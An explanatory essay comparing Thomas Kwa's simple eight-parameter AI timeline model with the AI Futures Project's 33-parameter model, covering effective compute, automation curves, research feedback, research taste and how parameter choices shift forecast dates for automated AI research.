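# Simple and detailed AI timeline models: what each leaves out and what each risks

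## What is an AI timeline model, and what makes one simple or detailed?

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, software and automation into a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. The milestone might be AI systems that can do 99% of the work of AI research, or that could replace a company's whole programming staff. Forecasters use models partly because asking experts gives such unstable answers. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites that survey as one of the reasons for modelling. Models still rest on guesses, but readers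 can find and change them.

People disagree about how many parameters an AI timeline model should have. Parameters are numbers the modeller must estimate or choose before the model gives an answer. The AI Futures Model has 33. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simplified version with 8 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The work took him about 15 hours.

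Kwa grants that detailed models can be more accurate and that some complexity is unavoidable, but he objects that they are also harder to understand and more sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. His example is the AI Futures Model, which relies on the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. One parameter in the model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date at which AI replaces a leading project's coders from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can define time horizon precisely enough to determine the parameter's value.

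The AI Futures Project's case for detail starts with the simplest available forecast, which extends METR's time-horizon trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart and finds the date when it reaches the horizon chosen to represent full automation of coding. This forecast leaves out several factors that could change the trend. Chip production, investment and energy may grow more slowly than they have recently, which would bend the trend down. AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it up. And if AI systems will one day beat people at tasks of every length, the trend has to become steeper than exponential at some point. A forecaster who ignores these effects has no particular reason to expect them to cancel out.

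Some of the gap between 33 and 8 arises because the AI Futures Model covers a longer period. It continues past the automation of coding to superintelligence, which requires half a dozen or so parameters for research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), while Kwa's model stops earlier. Where the two models overlap, their forecasts are close. Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research falls in 2032, and the AI Futures Model with median settings puts a "superhuman coder" in December 2031. But the milestones differ, and Kwa took his parameter values partly from existing timeline models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

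### From computing power to a date

Most models in this family share a chain of reasoning that starts with physical computing power, or compute. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Software efficiency measures this improvement relative to a reference date. A value of 5 means that a system now needs a fifth of the compute that an equally capable system needed then. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

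For example, Kwa has compute growing 2.6-fold a year in the near term and software efficiency growing 5-fold a year as of January 2026. If both start at 1 on that date, effective compute is 2.6 × 5 = 13 after one year and 6.76 × 25 = 169 after two years at the same rates. The company then has less than seven times its original computing power, but its best system performs like one that would have needed 169 times as much with the methods of January 2026. If the company had bought no chips, effective compute would still have reached 25, provided its researchers kept up their pace, which is doubtful because experiments need chips too. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent growth of effective compute for training at about tenfold a year, roughly similar to the 13-fold growth in this example.

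Effective compute depends on a separate measure of capability, because nobody can say that software efficiency rose fivefold without first deciding when two systems are equally capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in August 2026, and called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows a benchmark index by default, though the model's equations still use effective compute.

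The next link connects effective compute to the automated fraction, *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. Each task has a threshold, the level of effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it, so *f* rises as effective compute grows. In both models, *f* follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain.

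Automating some research tasks lets people get more research done. Suppose AI does a quarter of the tasks (*f* = 0.25) in negligible time. The staff can then put all their hours into the other three quarters and do 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as much research. This factor, which forecasters call uplift, is 2 at *f* = 0.5 and 100 at *f* = 0.99. METR's note puts *f* between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, so by Kwa's reckoning AI was already multiplying research labour by between 1.33 and 2.

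More research output raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which raises *f*, which raises research output again. Two effects slow this loop: improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and extra labour achieves less when the computing power for experiments does not grow with it. How fast the loop runs depends on how strong these effects are, and most of the disagreement between modellers is directly or indirectly about them.

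Running the chain once, with one value for each parameter, gives a single date. To get a distribution, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every parameter at random from a stated range, runs the chain and records the date. After many repetitions, the spread of recorded dates is the forecast.

### Where the two models come from

The oldest models in this line compared computers with brains. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's operations per second by 2010 and so reach human-level AI; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, and Ray Kurzweil used the same method to get 2029. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain, added an estimate of algorithmic progress to get effective compute, and reached a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff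 Model (2023) kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added the feedback loop, splitting research into many tasks that AI takes over one after another. With his settings, it gave 2040. GATE, released by the research institute Epoch in 2025, works in a similar way, includes the wider economy, and gives 2034. *AI 2027* (April 2025) used the time-horizon trend in place of the brain. The AI Futures Model, a rebuilt version of the *AI 2027* model, followed in December 2025, and two months later Kwa kept its feedback loop but dropped the time horizon.

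### What "simple" can mean

Parameter count by itself is a poor test of whether a model is simple or detailed, because one listed parameter can contain several numbers. Kwa's list of parameter assumptions has eight entries, but two of them are schedules, one for human labour and one for compute. The compute schedule alone contains growth factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.25 and turning points in 2029, 2030 and 2058, so counting each number separately would give a total well above eight.

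A model can also be simple because it represents few mechanisms. The straight-line extrapolation of time horizon represents almost none. Its slope combines the effects of compute growth, hiring, better algorithms and automation without separating them, which works as long as the mix stays the same. Kwa's model has few parameters, but it represents more mechanisms than a trend line because it separates compute from software and includes the feedback.

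The modeller also makes a judgement in choosing the functional form, meaning the shape of the equation that links two quantities, before setting any parameter. This judgement is easy to miss because it does not appear in a list of inputs. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) proposed estimating the speedup that AI gives to programmers and extrapolating it. The simplest version has three parameters, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median values for them were a present speedup of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for the speedup minus one, and a speedup of 20x at the point where AI replaces the coders.

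Anyone can check the result by hand. The speedup minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date in spring 2028. Raising the final threshold to 32x, the median in the full model, delays that date by less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months, which a survey of Anthropic's employees suggests if taken nearly at face value, moves it up to late 2027. Both changes are to visible parameters. The model also assumes that the doubling time stays constant throughout, and no parameter changes that. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation of coding.

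The choice of curve shape can matter more than any of those adjustments. When Kokotajlo ran the December 2025 model with a plain exponential for time horizon instead of his preferred faster-than-exponential curve, and changed nothing else, the predicted arrival of fully automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. One benefit of a detailed model's extra parameters is that they let people see and argue about a choice like this, which a simpler model would leave implicit, but someone has to supply a value for each parameter.

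### Leaving a mechanism out fixes its value

A model with fewer parameters usually assumes as much as one with more, and more firmly, because leaving a mechanism out gives it an exact value, often zero, with no uncertainty around it. Kwa is unusually open about this and lists what he changed. In the table, rho sets how easily one input can replace another. Zero is a middling case, and replacement gets harder as rho falls further below zero.

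| Mechanism | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Can extra work on some tasks make up for a shortage on others? | Slightly (rho = −2) | Never |
| Ceiling of the automation curve | 105%, so AI reaches full automation of coding at a finite level | 100%, which AI approaches and never reaches |
| Speed of a task once AI can do it | Somewhat above human speed at first, then rising | So fast that it never holds up the rest |
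| Can compute stand in for research labour? | Less easily (rho about −0.15) | More easily (rho = 0) |
| Research taste | A separate skill that AI acquires | No separate effect |
| Faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon | Possible | Ruled out |

Kwa assumes no substitution between tasks, no full automation and no faster-than-exponential growth, and describes these three choices as deliberately conservative, meaning they push the date later. He names only his treatment of labour and compute as pushing it earlier. His assumption that automated tasks never cause delay seems to do the same, since instant help speeds up research more than quick help does. So the simple model is not uniformly conservative, and counting its omissions doesn't show whether they push the date earlier or later overall.

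The detailed model also leaves out some effects. It does not represent AI speeding up chip design and manufacture, which amounts to assuming no speedup. It also assumes that training data improves in fixed proportion to algorithms. Forecasters use judgement to adjust for such gaps and call the result an all-things-considered forecast. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 in this way, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

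An omission does the most damage when the modeller hasn't noticed it. The *AI 2027* timeline model left out diminishing returns to software research. If AI doubled the pace of research, the model had software efficiency growing twice as fast forever, even after people had made many of the easy discoveries. This is equivalent to setting an exponent in Kwa's model to 0, when his own range is 0.3 to 1. The AI Futures Project writes that it did not realise it was making this assumption. When the group rebuilt the model, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because of diminishing returns. About one more came from including the compute that experiments use, which the old model had also left out.

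### Two kinds of error

Statisticians would call the *AI 2027* mistake bias. A model that leaves out something important gives forecasts that are off in a consistent direction, and better estimates of the remaining parameters do not correct this. Variance is the error that comes from estimating too many parameters from too little data, so slightly different evidence would have given a different date. More data reduces variance, but the bias remains until somebody adds the missing piece, which usually brings parameters that raise the variance again.

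Kwa's worry about the 33-parameter model is mostly about variance, and he mentions overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a small data set so that a model matches the past but predicts badly. Overfitting applies only loosely here, because a guess cannot overfit data that nobody used to make it. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values have empirical grounding and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and Kwa says much the same of his. Instead, careful people enter different guesses and get different dates, or one person's guesses change over time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the model came out, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of that change is presumably learning and some of it noise, and it is hard to say how much of each.

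Bias can also come from the evidence, and using fewer parameters will not remove it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the error affects both a trend line drawn through benchmark results and a 33-parameter model that uses them. Kwa's model takes no time horizon as an input, so the criticism applies to it less directly.

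A surprise in the opposite direction came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given that outcome a probability below 4%. Outsiders can't easily judge METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If the estimate holds up, the model was wrong because of bad parameter values, a missing mechanism or both, and the group could not reach strong conclusions about which.

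It responded by using both kinds of model. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for when AI could replace all human AI researchers. The detailed model, restricted to the simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gave February 2027. Lifland and colleagues say this date is earlier than the earliest simple forecast partly because that forecast leaves out the feedback from further automation, and partly because AI has already reached a higher level of research taste in most of the matching runs.

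## How does a simple model get from computing power to a date?

Kwa's model takes as given forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have and how many researchers they will employ. It then uses two equations to calculate how fast software efficiency improves and what share of AI research AI can do. The date it gives is when that share passes 99%. Kwa says that none of the equations' components is new to AI forecasting, though he hadn't seen anyone write them up in this form.

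### The equation for software progress

In the note that METR (2026) published, software efficiency *S* improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where *L* is the human research staff, *C* is compute and *f* is the automated fraction. The terms in *L* and *C*, multiplied together, give research output, which Kwa calls *R*.

The term L/(1 − f) is the staff, L, multiplied by the uplift, 1/(1 − f), since people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. AI does the automated tasks, but Kwa leaves its labour out of the equation because he assumes that humans are slower and so always limit the rate of progress.

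The exponent α then shrinks the gain. At α = 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.6-fold. The exponent on compute, ζ, has a middle value of 0.69, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises output about 24-fold. Economists call this way of combining inputs Cobb-Douglas. It assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other.

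The last term, S^(1 − β), represents diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R/S^β. Setting β to 0 would leave out diminishing returns, as the *AI 2027* model did. At β = 0.65, the middle of the range, research output must be 2.85 times as large after a fivefold improvement in efficiency to keep the same growth rate.

### The equation for automation

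The automated fraction follows from effective compute, C × S:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. *E_hac* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. When C × S equals *E_hac*, the expression inside σ is zero and *f* is 50%.

The automation velocity, *v*, sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*) for automation to rise from 50% to 73%, so a higher 1/*v* means slower automation. That factor is 4.5 when 1/*v* is 1.5 and 67 when 1/*v* is 4.2.

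Because *f* also appears in the equation for software progress, the two equations together produce the feedback loop between automation and research.

### The values Kwa put in

Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timeline models and from asking around.

| Quantity | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
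| f | Automated fraction | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026, which determines E_hac |
| 1/v | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | How fast software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | Returns to increasing labour and compute together | 0.8 to 1 |
| α/(α + ζ) | Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| L | Human research staff | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
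| C | Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, in which probability falls in a straight line from a peak to zero at each end of the range. The simulations never use values outside these ranges, such as a β of 1.1 or a 1/v of 5, which helps keep the spread of dates narrow.

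The table has no entry for time horizon. Part of the reason, as Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR, is that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Some tasks are also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To convert time horizon into research speedup, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting. Kwa avoids the conversion by starting the model from an estimate of uplift.

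### Working out a date by hand

If growth rates are constant, the model reduces to a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation below is an illustration, not Kwa's own, and uses values near the middle of his ranges.

At the growth rates of January 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so its natural logarithm rises by 2.57 a year. Automation is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), because its S-shaped curve then becomes a straight line. With 1/v = 2.8, the log-odds rise by 2.57/2.8 = 0.92 a year.

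Suppose AI could do 40% of AI research in January 2026. To reach 99%, the log-odds of that share have to rise by 5.0, from −0.41 to 4.60. At 0.92 a year, this takes about 5.5 years, which puts 99% automation in mid-2031. By then effective compute has grown 1.2 million-fold.

In this calculation, automation reaches 90% in late 2028, and the rise from 90% to 99% takes nearly half of the 5.5 years. For anyone who thinks 90% automation would already transform AI research, the forecast is effectively more than two years earlier than its headline date.

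The starting point has a modest effect on the date. Starting from 25% instead of 40% gives spring 2032, and starting from 50% gives January 2031. Newer evidence suggests a high starting point, at least at one company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the resulting uplift to research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. He settled on about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code.

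That figure is a serial uplift, which treats the gain as if every researcher worked 2.5 times faster. The February model uses parallel uplift, which treats the gain as if there were more researchers. Making everyone 2.5 times faster speeds up research more than having 2.5 times as many researchers, because a larger group has to coordinate. So the parallel equivalent is above 2.5 and *f* is above 60%, whereas the hand calculation puts *f* at about 48% in that quarter. Restarting the calculation from 60% moves the date from mid-2031 to the end of 2030.

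Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that this put too much weight on a single measure. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code has very little value, real output has grown only about 2.5-fold. The same formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, which fits the February range. Kwa agrees that wordy or barely useful code could lower the figure, but thinks only very large effects would bring it below 2. In the same note he puts current compute growth at 3x a year, above the 2.6x in his model. In the hand calculation, that difference changes the date by about three months.

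### What the full model changes

Growth rates change over time in the full model. The next table starts from the hand calculation and adds one feature of the model at a time, again using middle values. Its dates are also illustrative arithmetic, not Kwa's results.

| What the calculation includes | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Constant growth in compute and software | Mid-2031 |
| Compute growth slows from 2029; software still grows 5x a year | Autumn 2031 |
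| Software progress now depends on staff and compute, with diminishing returns | Mid-2033 |
| Automation also speeds up research | Autumn 2032 |

If software progress continues unaffected, the compute slowdown delays the date by only a few months, because compute still roughly doubles every year in the early 2030s. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled investment in compute as a cause of algorithmic progress, so a compute slowdown slows that progress too. If effective compute growth fell in proportion to compute growth from 2029, the hand calculation would give mid-2032, a year later than with constant growth.

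Diminishing returns cause the largest delay. Until 2029, growth in staff and compute raises research output about 2.2-fold a year, but output would have to grow 2.85-fold a year to keep software efficiency growing 5-fold. After 2029, when hiring slows sharply, staff and compute raise output only about 1.6-fold a year. Growth in software efficiency keeps slowing, and by 2032 it is less than threefold a year even with help from automation.

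The feedback from automation brings the date forward by about nine months, which is surprisingly little for a mechanism that people often treat as central to the subject. In a typical run of Kwa's model, AI research speeds up mainly because companies buy more chips. By autumn 2032, hiring and automation have together multiplied effective labour about 680-fold, but the exponent on labour, α, is so small that this raises research output only 4-fold. Compute has grown 220-fold, which raises output by a further factor of about 41.

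### Kwa's results

Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his list of observations. The difference hardly matters, since he says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. In most of the 40 simulated trajectories he plots, AI reaches 99% automation in the early to mid-2030s.

In Kwa's model, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software efficiency has risen at least 1,000-fold. The upper figure for efficiency is 10 million-fold in the summary and 100 million-fold in the observations. Kwa considers these gains clearly transformative, even though his model includes neither full automation nor superhuman research taste. He infers that very powerful AI could arrive on a "medium" timeline even if the mechanisms behind the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios never operate.

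To find out which guesses matter, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random and recorded the median date. The parameters β and 1/v moved the date most.

1/v has such a large effect because it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute has to grow. Going from 40% to 99% automation takes an 1,800-fold increase at 1/v = 1.5 and a 1.3-billion-fold increase at 1/v = 4.2. With constant growth rates, the model reaches 99% automation at the end of 2028 in the first case and in early 2034 in the second.

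The effect of β builds up over time. If research output doubles every year, software efficiency eventually settles at about 10-fold growth a year at β = 0.3, but only 2-fold at β = 1. Both values are within Kwa's range, and choosing between them requires a good measurement of past algorithmic progress. Kwa names that measurement as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines, along with how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks, which 1/v describes.

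The remaining parameters had modest effects. Shifting weight between labour and compute as contributors to research changes little, because both grow so quickly in the model. In simulations that reach 99% around 2030, though, each human or AI coder ends up with much less compute than today, while in those that take until 2035 the amount is about the same as now.

### How conservative is it?

A day after METR published the note, Kwa revised his list of three deliberately conservative assumptions. He kept the two that rule out full automation and substitution between tasks, and dropped the one that rules out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon.

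The forecast is sensitive to the shape of the automation curve near the top, where nobody has data. Kwa's model rules out full automation. If its curve had the AI Futures Model's ceiling of 105%, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, the hand calculation would give 99% automation in summer 2029, almost two years earlier.

Kwa dropped slower-than-exponential growth in capability from his list of assumptions, and now describes it as a consequence of leaving out research taste and of certain parameter choices. For software, the algebra supports this. A 1% improvement in software efficiency raises research output, through automation, by at most v × α percent, but it also makes further progress harder by β percent. The largest v × α that his ranges allow is 0.35/1.5 = 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3, so with staff and compute held fixed, software progress must slow down in every simulation. The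 model therefore can't be used to test whether AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace without more chips, because the parameter ranges rule that out in advance.

Kwa's model combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. He says this is the one simplification that shortens his timelines, but he expects the effect to be small because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

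He also names limits that could push the result either way. The model leaves out superhuman research taste. If that made research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress after AI takes over research could be much faster than his curves suggest. The model also leaves out the wider economy, where income from AI could pay for more chips and research. The note took about 15 hours of work and appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series METR labels rough and unpolished.

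### Would any reasonable model give a date before 2036?

Based on his experiments with this model and variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa thinks "any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036", unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

Several other models support him when they use recent data. GATE's date of 2034 is for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people do). According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs. Lifland's model median of late 2030 is also well before 2036, but it is for fully automated coding, and a superhuman researcher would come later. These models are closely related, though, so their agreement is weaker support than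 the number of models suggests.

This family of models used to give later dates. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive labour, based on simulations with the original inputs, and Cotra's median was 2050. That milestone is broader than automating AI research, which explains some of the gap. Most of the later shift in Davidson's model came from its inputs, because compute and algorithms both advanced faster than he had expected. The 2023 version still seems reasonable, since it had much the same structure and used the best numbers available. Kwa's claim therefore depends partly on growth rates as they looked in early 2026, which could later rise or fall.

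Kwa's own ranges also leave room for later dates. In the sensitivity analysis, the median reaches 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa says that a date after 2036 would need both a high 1/v and a high β, but his range for 1/v runs to 4.2, and his colleague David Rein prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2. If the triangular distribution peaks in the middle, about a tenth of the draws from Kwa's range are above 3.6, as would be about a sixth of the draws from Rein's. Someone who chose 1/v = 3.8 would be within Kwa's range and would get a median of 2036 or later without assuming that progress hits a wall.

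The exception for a wall is also very broad. Kwa defines a wall as something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in architecture, and companies finding no useful new ways to spend resources. His model already has compute and hiring slow down around then, and the other conditions don't require progress to stop either. Companies could run short of good new ideas, which would appear in the model as a higher β. If every such case counts as a wall, most of the reasons for expecting a later date become exceptions to the claim, which makes it hard to refute.

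Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives reasons of this kind. It predicts that shortages of experiment compute and real-world data will prevent a sudden acceleration driven by software. It also argues that trends in AI's economic impact point to full automation of remote work in around a decade, and predicts that those trends will slow. These dates don't directly contradict Kwa's, because remote work is a much broader target than AI research. But the doubts about software matter for Kwa's model, which gets more than half of its growth in effective compute from software. In the extreme case where software efficiency stays at its January 2026 level, compute growth on Kwa's schedule would still bring 99% automation, but only around the end of 2048. Someone who expects slow software progress could reasonably choose any date between 2032 and the end of 2048.

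So the claim holds for the medians of models like Kwa's, with the growth rates of early 2026 and mid-range values for 1/v, but it is too strong as a statement about all reasonable models. Even in models where it holds, a median before 2036 leaves a lot of probability on later years. Lifland's simulations gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving after 2062, and he moved that date to 2085 after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

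## What do the detailed models add?

Kwa's model forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research but not how quickly superintelligence would follow, and Kwa decides in advance how much computing power companies will buy. Three larger models remove one or both of these limits. The AI Futures Model continues past the automation of research to superintelligence. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE include the economy that pays for the chips, so progress in AI changes how much money goes into AI. The larger models also split up steps that Kwa covers with a single number, which accounts for many of their extra parameters.

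### How the AI Futures Model dates the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model uses the same equations throughout its three stages, but a different mechanism matters most in each. Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder, AI that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. This means that a present-day project with no human coders, using 5% of its compute to run these systems, would get as much done as one with only human coders.

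To predict when AI will reach this milestone, the model needs an estimate of the effective compute required, which the December 2025 version derives from time horizon. It combines METR's time-horizon measurements for AI systems released on different dates with estimates of the effective compute available on those dates. This gives a curve of time horizon against effective compute. The modeller decides how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extends the curve to that length to find the effective compute at which AI can do all coding tasks. An estimate of today's coding uplift helps determine the rest of the automation curve.

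The time horizon required for an Automated Coder is mostly a guess. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every four months, roughly its recent pace, choosing the longer one makes the forecast almost three and a half years later.

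Partly because of this problem, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives in August 2026. In the first, the modeller specifies how fast coding uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the effective compute at which automation is complete. The second uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The modeller has to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Each forecaster runs all three versions and takes a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift.

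The three versions gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

The August version also corrected an error in converting dates to effective compute. The old version treated the present rate of progress as if people were achieving it without AI's help. As AI began to speed up research, this error would have led the model to underestimate how much effective compute each gain in time horizon had taken, and so would have made the Automated Coder seem closer than it was.

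### From coding to research

Kwa calculates research output by multiplying labour and compute, each raised to a power. The AI Futures Model takes several steps to reach the same quantity. It splits the company's compute into fixed shares for training, experiments and running AI coders. It then assigns tasks to human and AI coders in the most productive way and combines their work into a total amount of coding labour.

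It then takes roughly the square root of that total to convert parallel uplift (having more engineers) into serial uplift (having faster ones). The December version's median estimate was that AI gave leading companies the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.8 is 1.34, so this was like making every engineer 1.34 times as fast. Even the equivalent of a hundred times as many engineers would only be like making each one ten times as fast.

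Experiments also need chips, so faster coding eventually stops helping. One parameter is the pace of research if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra compute. Its 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace, so automating all coding could at most double the speed of research or could transform it. No company has ever had unlimited coders, so this can't be measured directly. But two people who disagree about whether an Automated Coder would matter can at least find out that they disagree about this number.

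The developers considered removing one simplification, the fixed shares of compute, but had trouble deciding what the best split would be. A company that wanted the most capable system by the end of the year should spend all its compute on experiments at first and then switch all of it to training, but building deadlines like that into the model seemed unnatural.

### Research taste

In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency *S* improves at the rate

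S′ = T × X × S^(1 − β)

where *X* is the output of experiments, *T* is research taste and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find, as in Kwa's model. A company whose taste is twice as high gets twice as much progress from the same experiments.

The model measures taste relative to the median researcher at a leading AI company, whose taste is set to 1. In Lifland's December parameters, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, AI's taste rises by the same number of standard deviations.

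AI takes over the choice of experiments from each researcher whom it surpasses. At first this makes little difference. If the AI system has the taste of a median researcher, it replaces the judgement of the weaker half of the staff, and the company's average taste rises by only about 12%. An AI system one standard deviation better raises it by about 46%, and one that matches the top researcher raises it 3.4-fold. (These are illustrative calculations from the parameters above.)

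Stage 2 ends at that last level, when AI makes human researchers obsolete. The AI Futures Project calls such an AI a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long Stage 2 takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research.

There is little data on any of this. The developers estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. A survey with 12 responses gave some support to the assumption that each standard deviation adds about the same percentage. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, because of a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo's rate was already 3. To get from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's,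 AI needs about 30% more orders of magnitude of effective compute at Lifland's rate than at Kokotajlo's.

Kwa leaves research taste out in his note for METR. He treats early taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and he ignores superhuman taste because he isn't trying to model what happens afterwards. He also doubts that a company's average taste is the right measure, since a few top researchers can set the direction for everyone else. The developers had planned to replace the average with a better measure but ran out of time.

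### After full automation

Stage 3 covers self-improvement once AI does all the research. Whether it accelerates without more chips depends on *m*, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. With compute and the output of experiments fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, S, is proportional to S^(m − β). Each gain in software therefore speeds up the next if *m* is larger than β, because AI's taste improves faster than research gets harder, while progress slows down if *m* is smaller.

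The AI Futures Project calls the first case a taste-only singularity. It happens in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's December parameters. It doesn't happen with his median values, where each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. Kwa's parameter ranges rule out this kind of acceleration in every simulation. The extra parameters clearly matter here, since a reader can use the AI Futures Project's model, but not Kwa's, to estimate the chance of a taste-only singularity.

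The answer still depends on extrapolating far beyond the research judgement anyone has observed in humans. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the top human researcher as the top researcher is above the median. In the taste equation, before any upper limit applies, this means a taste of 3.7³, or about 51 times the median. Raising the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, as Lifland did in August, increases that to 64 times.

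In Lifland's December results, going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. The developers later noticed that they had left out the time it takes to train a new system, which a company must do before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The August version simulates this training, which makes the stages after full automation somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

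### Where the 33 parameters go

Grouping the parameters by function gives roughly the following picture.

| Part of the model | Examples | What the values rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Growth in staff and compute; shares of compute for each use | Recent data, then judgement about later years |
| Requirement for an Automated Coder | Current time horizon and its doubling time; whether doublings get easier; horizon required | METR's measurements for the first two; judgement for the others |
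| Coding automation | Current uplift; shape of the automation curve; speed of AI coders; loss from working in parallel | Surveys and studies for uplift; mostly judgement for the rest |
| Experiments | Slowdown from having a tenth of the compute; pace of research with unlimited coders | Estimates of hypothetical cases |
| Software progress | Growth in software efficiency in 2024; how fast improvements get harder | Uncertain measurements of past progress |
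| Research taste | Top researcher against median; AI's taste when coding is automated; its rate of improvement | Small surveys, comparisons with other skills and judgement |
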